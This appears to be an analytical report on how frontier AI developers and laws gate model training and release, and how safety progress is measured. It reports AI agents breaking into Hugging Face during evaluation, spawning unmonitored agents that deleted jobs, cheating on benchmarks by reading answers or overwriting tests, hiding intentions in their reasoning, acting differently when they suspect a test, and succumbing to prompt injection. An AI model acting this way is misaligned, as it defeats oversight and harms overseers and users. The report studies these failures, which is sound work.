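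A company may have innocent reasons for keeping its voluntary policy separate from its legal framework, since legal definitions of catastrophic risk differ from the ones it may find useful. But a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is probably not enforceable as part of the legal framework. SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives some protection against a company publishing a policy and then ignoring it.

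The RAISE Act will add penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations and a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Like SB 53, it will require large developers to publish their own safety rules and won't require a state official to approve a model.

The incident rules cover R1 better than R2. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. If an agent breaks into a computer without hurting anyone, that counts only in narrower circumstances, for example if the agent deceived its developer to get around controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to learn from every breach of R2 needs a stricter internal rule than California's.

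### Conditions tied to a model's abilities

The three company policies tie safety work mainly to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer should strengthen its safeguards. A model may cross a threshold at any stage.

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns automated research. The first weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help people with only basic technical training. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that any frontier developer make a strong argument that neither its products nor stolen weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. These are the same two routes as in the fault tree for R1.

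The measures listed for this threshold include classifiers, checks on trusted users, paid searches for weaknesses and security controls, but not data filtering. A developer could therefore meet the recommendation without doing R1.2. The policy allows a model that has learned every key step, with other safeguards to prevent it from revealing them.

It can be hard to establish that a condition applies, as with the threshold for automated research. One way AI can meet this threshold is by doubling the rate of progress, compared with both the rate expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen without it. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods each improve training threefold in a year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. This is much harder than doubling researchers'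 productivity, because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

Anthropic rewrote this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is supposed to mark the start of runaway improvement, and a steady trend gives less reason to expect that.

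METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's August risk assessment with access to private data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it was less sure than the company about the early warning threshold and found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed it.

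Five days after that review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), bases this decision on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress, not on current models. One day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the system card covers a single model, while the filing covers the company's research as a whole.

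Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the public version leaves out important information. A company-wide finding about the future may not trigger that duty for Mythos 5.2. Development can continue after a model crosses the threshold, but crossing it leads to plans for stronger security, fuller records and better alignment assessments, most of which Anthropic had already begun.

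OpenAI's thresholds are closer to fixed conditions. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet tighter controls, including isolated test environments and restricted access to tools and networks. Further tests confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, designated it the company's first Critical model.

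OpenAI tightened containment more than three weeks before it was sure the condition applied. Acting before a threshold is confirmed is sensible when tests are slow, because a model can do damage while its developer is still deciding how to classify it.

### The stages before release

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were under evaluation. The company had not released the model involved, so no condition on public release could have prevented the harm. METR later found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR began testing the company's monitoring system. OpenAI says it now monitors every run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

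OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the break-in and the findings about Astra as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and built a monitoring system that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. That is fast enough to limit an attack but too slow for R2.6, which requires a monitor to block an action before it takes effect. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI also lost two weeks of reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and is now adding alignment and security measures earlier in development.

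The existing Preparedness Framework partly covered internal use. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed version 2's attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it noted that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In the terms used for R2.6, the framework names a safeguard but omits the response measure.

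Anthropic allows temporary internal deployment before an alignment audit is complete. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no rule on this, though Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment. There is a reasonable case for the exception, because ordinary work by staff can reveal behaviour that staged tests miss, and an audit that takes weeks would otherwise delay everyone who needs the model, including safety researchers.

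If the exception lets staff use the model before there is evidence for R2.5, then containment, narrow permissions and monitoring have to be strong enough for a model that may not stop at its limits. A developer that copies the exception could reduce the risk by giving early users fewer tools and ending their access on a set date unless the audit is finished.

Anthropic's duty to publish doesn't fill this gap. The company must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of concluding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, but staff may have been using the model for some time before the company reaches that conclusion. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to deploy the model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable. That explanation is useful for learning from mistakes but comes too late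 to prevent them.

European law has a similar weak point. The AI Act mainly covers models that companies place on the market, and its preamble exempts a model used purely for internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Code's tests apply during development when a company intends to sell the model, but a model used only to help build other models is harder to bring under the rules.

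### Anthropic's decisions of November 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation and announces voluntary steps that affect three gates.

**Before pretraining**, Anthropic is delaying its next run by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that no incident prompted the delay. Part of the time is for work on R1.5, which is due before pretraining begins. Scripps News reported that the company is setting up new computing systems that better protect the weights.

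When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before staff use it for research to make future models more capable. Staff may use it for safety and security work during that time. The rule is an experiment.

**Before general release**, Anthropic has paused new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Under the allocation for R1, inadequate filters would fail to meet R1.4, and holding the model back is the correct response.

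The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how the first two steps would affect the pace of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, but adds that the true figure is probably slightly higher. The effect is small because staff can spend the six weeks on experiments and on improving existing models, so the later run starts from a better position.

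The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic repeats it for every new model. Lifland estimates that repeating it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model of AI progress and finds a 37-day delay to superintelligence. The estimates differ partly because they are for different milestones.

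Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude would be needed to reach a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by at most 84 days, even if all research stopped during each wait. The real delay should be shorter because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

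These forecasts depend on assumptions about how fast AI will speed up its own development, and Lifland calls the results highly uncertain. They also measure only how much later dangerous abilities arrive. Even if the delay didn't postpone those abilities, it was worthwhile for R1.5 if six weeks are enough to make the weights much harder to steal. But two or three days would give society very little extra time, if that is Anthropic's aim.

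Outsiders have trouble judging either aim. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The article does note that Anthropic told prospective investors in an October filing that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so the company probably did move the date. But outsiders can't check whether security has reached the required standard until Anthropic publishes that standard.

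### Fixed conditions or public goals

Anthropic made this decision at its own discretion, under a policy that no longer contains a general rule for when to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with recommendations for the industry and a roadmap of its own goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

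Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not arisen when it wrote the policy, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

The second reason is that nobody can write good conditions far in advance. Anthropic found lists of required controls for future models too rigid. The first version of its policy also required evaluations every three months, and the company concluded that this deadline made teams test often at the expense of quality. In notes on the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) reports that one set of evaluations was three days late because staff were improving it. This counted as a failure under the fixed deadline, although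 the delay made the tests better.

By February 2026 the thresholds had also become hard to test. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and required more subjective judgement than the company wanted.

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, accepts part of this reasoning in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, and values the roadmap and Risk Reports for the information they provide. But it worries that these still rely largely on the company's own account, and that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without offering anything in return. Thezvi doubts that reports can restrain a company that wants to game them, because they work only when the company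 writing them respects their spirit.

The argument about competitors is much stronger for some requirements than for others. A company that halted for several years could lose its place at the frontier. Correct instructions for test agents (R2.3) and a closed internet connection (R2.1) take very little time or money, so a rival's carelessness is no reason to leave them optional. Anthropic could make such requirements fixed conditions and stay flexible about long delays. Some conditions are also harder to write in advance than others. Nobody knows what evidence would show that a far more capable model has no harmful aims, but engineers already know how to check which systems an agent can reach.

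Companies could also change their fixed conditions. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next level of security had to withstand. It adopted that level for Claude Opus 4 eight days later. The company argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. R1.5 covers any single employee, so it would have been harder to meet than the amended standard. The old system did help outsiders, because Anthropic had to publish the amendment and critics could see exactly what it had relaxed.

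A roadmap can preserve some of that advantage. Anthropic must publish changes to its goals and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a public archive of finished and altered goals. The public would be able to see a missed goal, but missing it would not by itself prevent the next training run.

Anthropic's two remaining firm promises to delay both concern models that cross the research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless,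 which may well be the usual situation because the leading American companies are so close together.

The other companies have made similar reservations. When OpenAI updated its framework, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework requires OpenAI to confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry, because one company's precautions protect society only if others take them too.

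Critics who want a much slower pace also disagree with Anthropic about the remedy. Lifland favours limits on the computing power companies may use for AI research over rules that block models at certain levels of ability. Computing power is easier to measure than ability, but limiting it would not establish whether a particular model satisfies R1 or R2, so a developer would still need separate conditions for those.

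### Who can waive a gate

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment may continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision only if it depends heavily on the argument that other developers create similar risks anyway.

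The same officer approves decisions about models, interprets the policy and receives reports that colleagues have broken it. Anthropic has added some protections against the risks of this overlap. Staff can report anonymously, at least one executive outside the officer's chain of command can receive reports, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report without redactions. The Trust can request an outside review, but the reviewer's findings are advisory and can't stop a model. About once a year, another outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but doesn't judge whether the resulting decisions were safe.

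The board can also change the policy itself if the chief executive and the officer propose the change and the board first consults the Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it could lawfully remove a condition and publish the change on the same day.

OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership decides and may accept the remaining risk, though the board can reverse the decision. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release.

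In each company, then, the people who can waive a gate also answer for the company's commercial results. This doesn't make their decisions wrong, and both Anthropic and OpenAI accepted costly delays in 2026, but it makes a record of each waiver important. For R1 or R2, the record would state who allowed the model through, which level it had missed, what temporary safeguards applied and when the team must meet the original level.

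The EU, California and New York don't require companies to get a regulator's approval before training or releasing a frontier model. Several leading companies have signed an agreement with President Trump to police their own models, according to Scripps News. Amodei's proposals would legally require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or deploy it internally. The government could block either step, or a public release, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. The proposals would also lengthen the wait before a new model helps to build its successors to between 60 and 90 days.

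Lifland supports giving the government that power, but expects disputes over almost every use of it because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. A regulator would face the same problem as the companies, but would not profit from letting the model proceed.

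## Measuring progress on safety requirements

Whoever decides whether a model may pass a gate needs to know how much danger remains. Companies and outside evaluators mostly report what is easier to measure, such as finished projects, test scores or the share of traffic a monitor checks. These figures can all improve while the danger stays the same or grows.

### Four kinds of progress

| Kind of progress | Example for R1 | What it leaves open |
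|---|---|---|
| Work completed | Engineers have installed a new output filter | Whether the filter works |
| Safeguard performance | The filter misses 2% of dangerous answers in tests | Whether all traffic passes through it |
| Coverage | The filter checks 99% of the traffic | What happens in the other 1% |
| Remaining risk | The chance that someone completes a key step with the model's help this year | Nobody can measure it directly |

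Suppose people send a service 10,000 dangerous requests a year, and the model would answer all of them. A filter checks 90% of the traffic and misses 5% of the dangerous answers it checks. It therefore misses 450 answers, and another 1,000 go unchecked, so 1,450 reach users. If engineers cut the miss rate to 1%, a fivefold improvement, the total would fall by only about a quarter, to 1,090. Checking 99% of the traffic with the original 5% miss rate would do more, reducing the total to 595. If the number of dangerous requests then tripled, the total would rise to 1,785, more than at the start.

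Anthropic had a gap of this kind for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported the gap, citing the company's August 2026 Risk Report. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, about 50,000 people took part in the chats, which bypassed the classifiers because they carried an "internal use" flag. The classifiers' miss rate in tests therefore did not apply to those chats. Anthropic's main worry was that it might have made similar mistakes elsewhere. It also raised its February risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

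High coverage helps little if the uncovered part is the most dangerous. In another incident from the same Risk Report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which also ran unmonitored and without permission checks. Staff noticed only because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use.

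Risk can also rise because the model has become more capable. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it called the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and concluded that it would have to speed up its safety work to keep risks low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had completed several safety goals in the meantime.

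These ratings are the closest thing to a public measure of remaining risk, but they are coarse. Thezvi points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so outsiders can't tell whether the risk rose by 10% or tenfold. Anthropic also distinguishes absolute risk, the risk if every developer had similar models and practices, from marginal risk, the risk its own systems add to that from other developers. Marginal risk can fall without any safety work if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model.

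### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, part of the policy the company adopted in February 2026, is an unusually detailed public record of its safety goals. Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves each former goal's original wording, target date and often the company's stated confidence, so readers can compare each goal with what the company did.

| Goal | Test set in advance | Target date in 2026, unless stated | Result | What the test measured |
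|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data retention | Write an internal report | 1 April | Finished 29 March | Work |
| Ambitious security research | Choose and begin one to three projects | 1 April | Finished by 2 April | Work |
| Trial of extreme security, first phase | List the components needed and estimate costs and timelines | 15 May, then 30 September | "Broadly achieved" | Work |
| Automated red-teaming | Find more substantial weaknesses than all bug bounty participants | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October 2026 | Performance of a testing method |
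| Upholding Claude's Constitution | Several, including "thoroughly" testing the company's alignment arguments | 1 October | Retired 19 October | Work and coverage |

Anthropic judged all of these results itself. It was highly confident that it would write the data retention report and begin the security projects. It was only moderately confident of meeting the red-teaming goal and parts of the Constitution goal, from which it would learn more about its models and safeguards. A simple count of completed goals would weight easy and hard ones equally.

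The red-teaming goal had the best test. A bug bounty pays outsiders to find ways past a company's safeguards, and Anthropic promised in February to develop an internal method that matched or exceeded the collective ability of bounty participants. It tested that method in the 24 comparisons mentioned earlier, which paired eight questions from bounties run between April and September with three generations of biological weapons classifiers. The automated method beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

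This result is strong but narrower than the goal. Anthropic had promised to compare all the findings in aggregate, but the published figures compare the system with the best single submission for each pair. A group that finds twenty different ways past a filter may have learned more than a system that finds one slightly better way. The 24 pairs also come from only eight questions, so they are not 24 independent tests. And the bounty participants may not be the strongest attackers. Thezvi concluded from the August Risk Report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was much better at finding new weaknesses than Anthropic's other methods.

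The goal mainly measured how well Anthropic can attack its own classifiers. Better attacks reduce the risk only when engineers use them to repair the classifiers. Until then, the result is partly bad news, because an outsider with similar automation might find the same weaknesses.

The security goal that slipped from May to September was to try out, on a small scale, how Anthropic would work under extreme security, including isolated networks. On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic announced the delay and said it was moving resources to a broader security programme that would do more for safety. If that was correct, the delay reduced the remaining risk even though the company completed less of the planned work. In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments but had not focused on matching physical security controls, which the project description had included.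 The company could still meet the formal test, which required only an inventory and a preliminary analysis.

The alignment goal was harder to judge because "thoroughly" had no number attached. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tested its alignment arguments "not as extensively as we had intended", but readers can't tell whether it did 80% or 20% of the intended work. A scale and a minimum level, as in Planguage, would have made this clear.

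Under the same goal, Anthropic checked a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with Claude's Constitution, which describes how the model should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. Stopping is reasonable if the existing reviews are good, but a sample can easily miss a fault in one dataset among many. In August, Anthropic disclosed that a bug in one dataset had taught an early version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to misbehave, when the data was only meant to teach it to report misbehaviour. The company noticed and restarted training from a point before the error.

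Anthropic's current goal of completing a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027 has a related weakness. Its roadmap also describes security as depending on the weakest link, which a count of improvements cannot measure. The company could finish 90% of the list and still leave open the one way in that a thief needs. A staged theft of the weights, like the one in the allocation for R1.5, would be a better test.

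### What a clean test can show

Many safety claims rest on a test in which nothing went wrong. If a safeguard fails in a share *p* of cases and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence, set this chance to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

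p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The sample sizes given earlier for R2.6 and in the allocation tables follow from this rule. For example, 300 trials without a failure support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, and 30,000 support 1 in 10,000. Even that limit may be too weak for a large service, since at that rate a million dangerous requests would produce 100 dangerous answers.

One failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n. One failure in 300 trials therefore supports a limit of 1.6%, and a team would need about 475 trials with a single failure to support 1%. The team also can't repeat the test until it passes and report only the last attempt. If the true failure rate is 1%, about 1 in 20 batches of 300 trials will have no failures by luck. After 14 batches, the chance that at least one had no failures is about 50%.

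### Why attackers and changed conditions break the bound

The 3/n bound is valid only if future cases resemble the trials, but attackers look for cases that don't. Suppose a certain phrase always defeats a filter, and a random test prompt has one chance in a million of containing it. A test with 30,000 prompts has a 97% chance of missing the phrase, and would then support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Once somebody posts the phrase online, anyone who uses it can defeat the filter every time.

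An attack that works on one model can also work on others. In a 2025 competition organised by the security company Gray Swan, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on AI agents. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that a single attack prompt worked 58% of the time on one Google model, 50% on another and 45% on a third. Instructions hidden in web pages, documents or emails succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks, so a test that used only direct attacks would have greatly underestimated the danger. One attempt led to a violation in 20% to 60% of cases, and ten attempts nearly always did.

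Those models are now old, but the problem remains. In March 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported the results of another competition, with 13 models and more than 272,000 attacks, in which every model failed at least once.

Conditions can also change without an attacker. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents cheat when honest work is difficult. In one task, an agent has to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, but the image file points to another file that contains the coordinates. Noticing the pointer doesn't count as cheating unless the agent then reads the coordinates.

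The researchers also repeated a chess test designed by others, in which an agent could cheat by consulting a chess program, and changed one sentence of the instructions. The original sentence asked the agent to show that it could beat the best chess algorithms, which is practically impossible. The new one asked it to show its ability against other players. The share of games in which GPT-6 Astra cheated fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's share fell from 30% to zero. Because each condition had only 20 games, Claude Fable 5.1's true rate under the new instructions could plausibly be as high as about 14%.

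The software around a model can matter as much as the wording. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with its developer's own agent software and in 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. A developer that tests R2.5 with its own software therefore learns little about how the model will behave in a customer's software.

### Trackers that compare models

Independent tests let outsiders compare models without relying on the developers. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which has 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the task properly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

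A cheating rate of 0.8% can still mean frequent cheating. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan explains that agents have chances to cheat many times a day, so small rates add up. An agent with 100 such chances a day, each with an independent 0.8% risk, would cheat at least once on about 55% of days.

Another weakness is the small number of scenarios. Repeated runs show how a model behaves in those 25 situations but reveal little about others. Even if the 25 were a random sample of ordinary work and a model never cheated in any of them, it might still cheat in up to about 11% of ordinary work situations.

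CheatBench tested some of the same models and got much higher rates:

| Model | Gray Swan's tracker | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Between 0.7% and 9.5% | 47% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

The two tests agree fairly well about which models are best and worst, but not about how often any of them cheats. Such benchmarks are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting the number of incidents. CheatBench's overall score averages ten very different kinds of task. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46% overall but cheated in 100% of the office-work cases and 2% of the board games. A company choosing an agent for office work should therefore use the score for that category instead of the average.

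Rankings also depend on the hazard. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of its runs, but two of the company's newer models were the most resistant to malicious instructions hidden in content. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open-weight model from NVIDIA.

Gray Swan has a possible conflict of interest because it also does private evaluations for AI companies, sells security products, and developed 12 of the benchmarks with NVIDIA. However, it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps control of the findings and lets others examine the results. NVIDIA scored poorly, which suggests that the partnership did not bias the results in its favour.

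### An index that compares companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing, and could weight the indicators as they wished. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each of six areas, then averaged those results to get each company's overall grade. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

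The index mostly measures what work companies have completed and how openly they describe it. The institute acknowledges that it relies on public information, cannot verify companies' claims and has trouble distinguishing poor safety from poor disclosure. It could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely publish such details. A company could therefore score well and still fail R1.5.

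Averaging can also hide weaknesses in individual areas. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems. The B+ partly offsets the D+ in the overall grade, although publishing more information would not stop a dangerous system. Publishing the lowest area grade next to the overall grade would make such weaknesses easier to see.

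OpenAI ranked first in the index for risk assessment because of its broad tests and outside evaluations, based on evidence up to 3 June. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. One incident doesn't discredit the index, but running a broad range of tests evidently doesn't ensure that the tests themselves are safe.

Changes over time are somewhat easier to interpret because 35 of the indicators came from the previous edition, but the institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C could therefore reflect worse practices, the new indicators or the added panelist.

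### Training towards the test

A measure becomes less useful when developers train a model to do well on it, since the model may learn to score well without acquiring the property being measured. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, and the model also began to deceive and sabotage. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that further training made the model appear well behaved in conversation, but it still misbehaved in programming. A test limited to conversation would therefore have greatly overstated the model's improvement.

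Anthropic found a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in its training instructions that it may exploit flaws in the scoring. The model still learns to cheat, but it is much less likely to generalize from cheating to deception and sabotage.

Training can also make a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, unreliable as evidence. Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* describes a 2025 OpenAI study in which researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat. The model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating, so a monitor that read only its reasoning would have reported an improvement.

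In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that models' reasoning had accidentally influenced the reward in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had previously believed that it had removed nearly all such leaks, but then found more. It concluded that the leaks had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. When Anthropic later built a new monitor for its training tasks, it modified the monitor to avoid rewarding models for evading it. Developers can also keep some tests out of training and use them only to check the final result.

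Agents sometimes pass a test by finding its answers or tampering with it. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit in which 16 of 464 successful runs on a hacking benchmark relied on published solutions or overwritten tests. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built an agent that scored 100% on a programming benchmark by making every test report a pass. Such scores exaggerate a model's abilities, so they can trigger safeguards too early or hide the effect of a safeguard that removed knowledge. Evaluators can restrict internet access and review records of the runs, but NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its own reviews may have missed some cases.

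### Models that recognise tests

Good test results are weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use if it behaves well only when it recognises a test. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek rewards, and it cheated significantly less when the instructions described the task as a test for cheating. In CheatBench, agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 74.6% of cases, compared with 62.3% for the others. This comparison is inconclusive because some models and tasks may produce both more suspicion and more cheating, and an agent may recognise a test without saying so.

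The opposite mistake, taking a real environment for a simulation, is also dangerous. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes Anthropic's account of an incident with Mythos 5. The model correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, but concluded that it was in a simulation. The earliest incident Anthropic disclosed went unnoticed for about three months.

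Monitoring real use avoids some of these problems but has its own errors. METR (2025) found that the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of bad behaviour when they wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs. If an agent misbehaves in one run in 1,000, a monitor that catches 85% of bad behaviour at that false-alarm rate would find 85 real cases in 100,000 runs and raise nearly 5,000 false alarms. METR also notes that its collection contains few natural examples of worrying behaviour and that its staged examples are often obvious.

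Anthropic uses a second filter to cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two categories this filter also discards most of the real cases. A fall in reported misbehaviour could therefore mean that the agents have improved, or just that the filter has become stricter. Planting known cases and counting how many reach a human reviewer would help distinguish the two.

### Tests that become too easy

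A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish them. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research were saturated by August 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A saturated test of a dangerous ability can't rule that ability out, so the developer has to rely on weaker evidence.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote that the evidence in the February Risk Report, taken alone, would probably not have persuaded it that the risk was very low. It recommended that Anthropic improve its staff surveys, for instance by using a larger sample and collecting more detailed answers, and report other early signs of progress.

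Anthropic has since introduced a harder test, in which models must find the causes of real problems that its staff have solved. Its unreleased Model 2 succeeded in 62.8% of cases, and the company estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would reach 85%. Setting that level before any model reaches it is good practice. But Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which biases comparisons with later models against Mythos Preview.

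### Safety scores that track ability

A safety score may rise or fall mainly because a model has become more capable. In CheatBench, an agent has to find an opportunity to cheat before it can take it, so

chance of cheating = chance of finding an opportunity × chance of taking it

Suppose an old model finds an opportunity to misbehave in 20% of runs and takes it half the time, for a score of 10%. A new model finds an opportunity in 90% of runs and takes it 30% of the time, for a score of 27%. The new model looks worse, although it is less likely to misbehave when it finds an opportunity.

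Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came across fewer opportunities than newer models and were less likely to take the ones they found. Limited ability therefore explains only part of their lower scores. Reporting the chance of finding an opportunity separately from the chance of taking it would show whether a developer had made its model more honest or only less observant.

Greater ability can also improve a safety score. A more capable model may be better at spotting a dangerous request disguised as a story, even if its developer has done no extra safety work. This does not happen with every measure. In the 2025 competition, agents' general ability had little connection to their resistance to attack. A developer can measure what a safeguard adds by training two otherwise identical models, one with the safeguard and one without, and comparing their scores.
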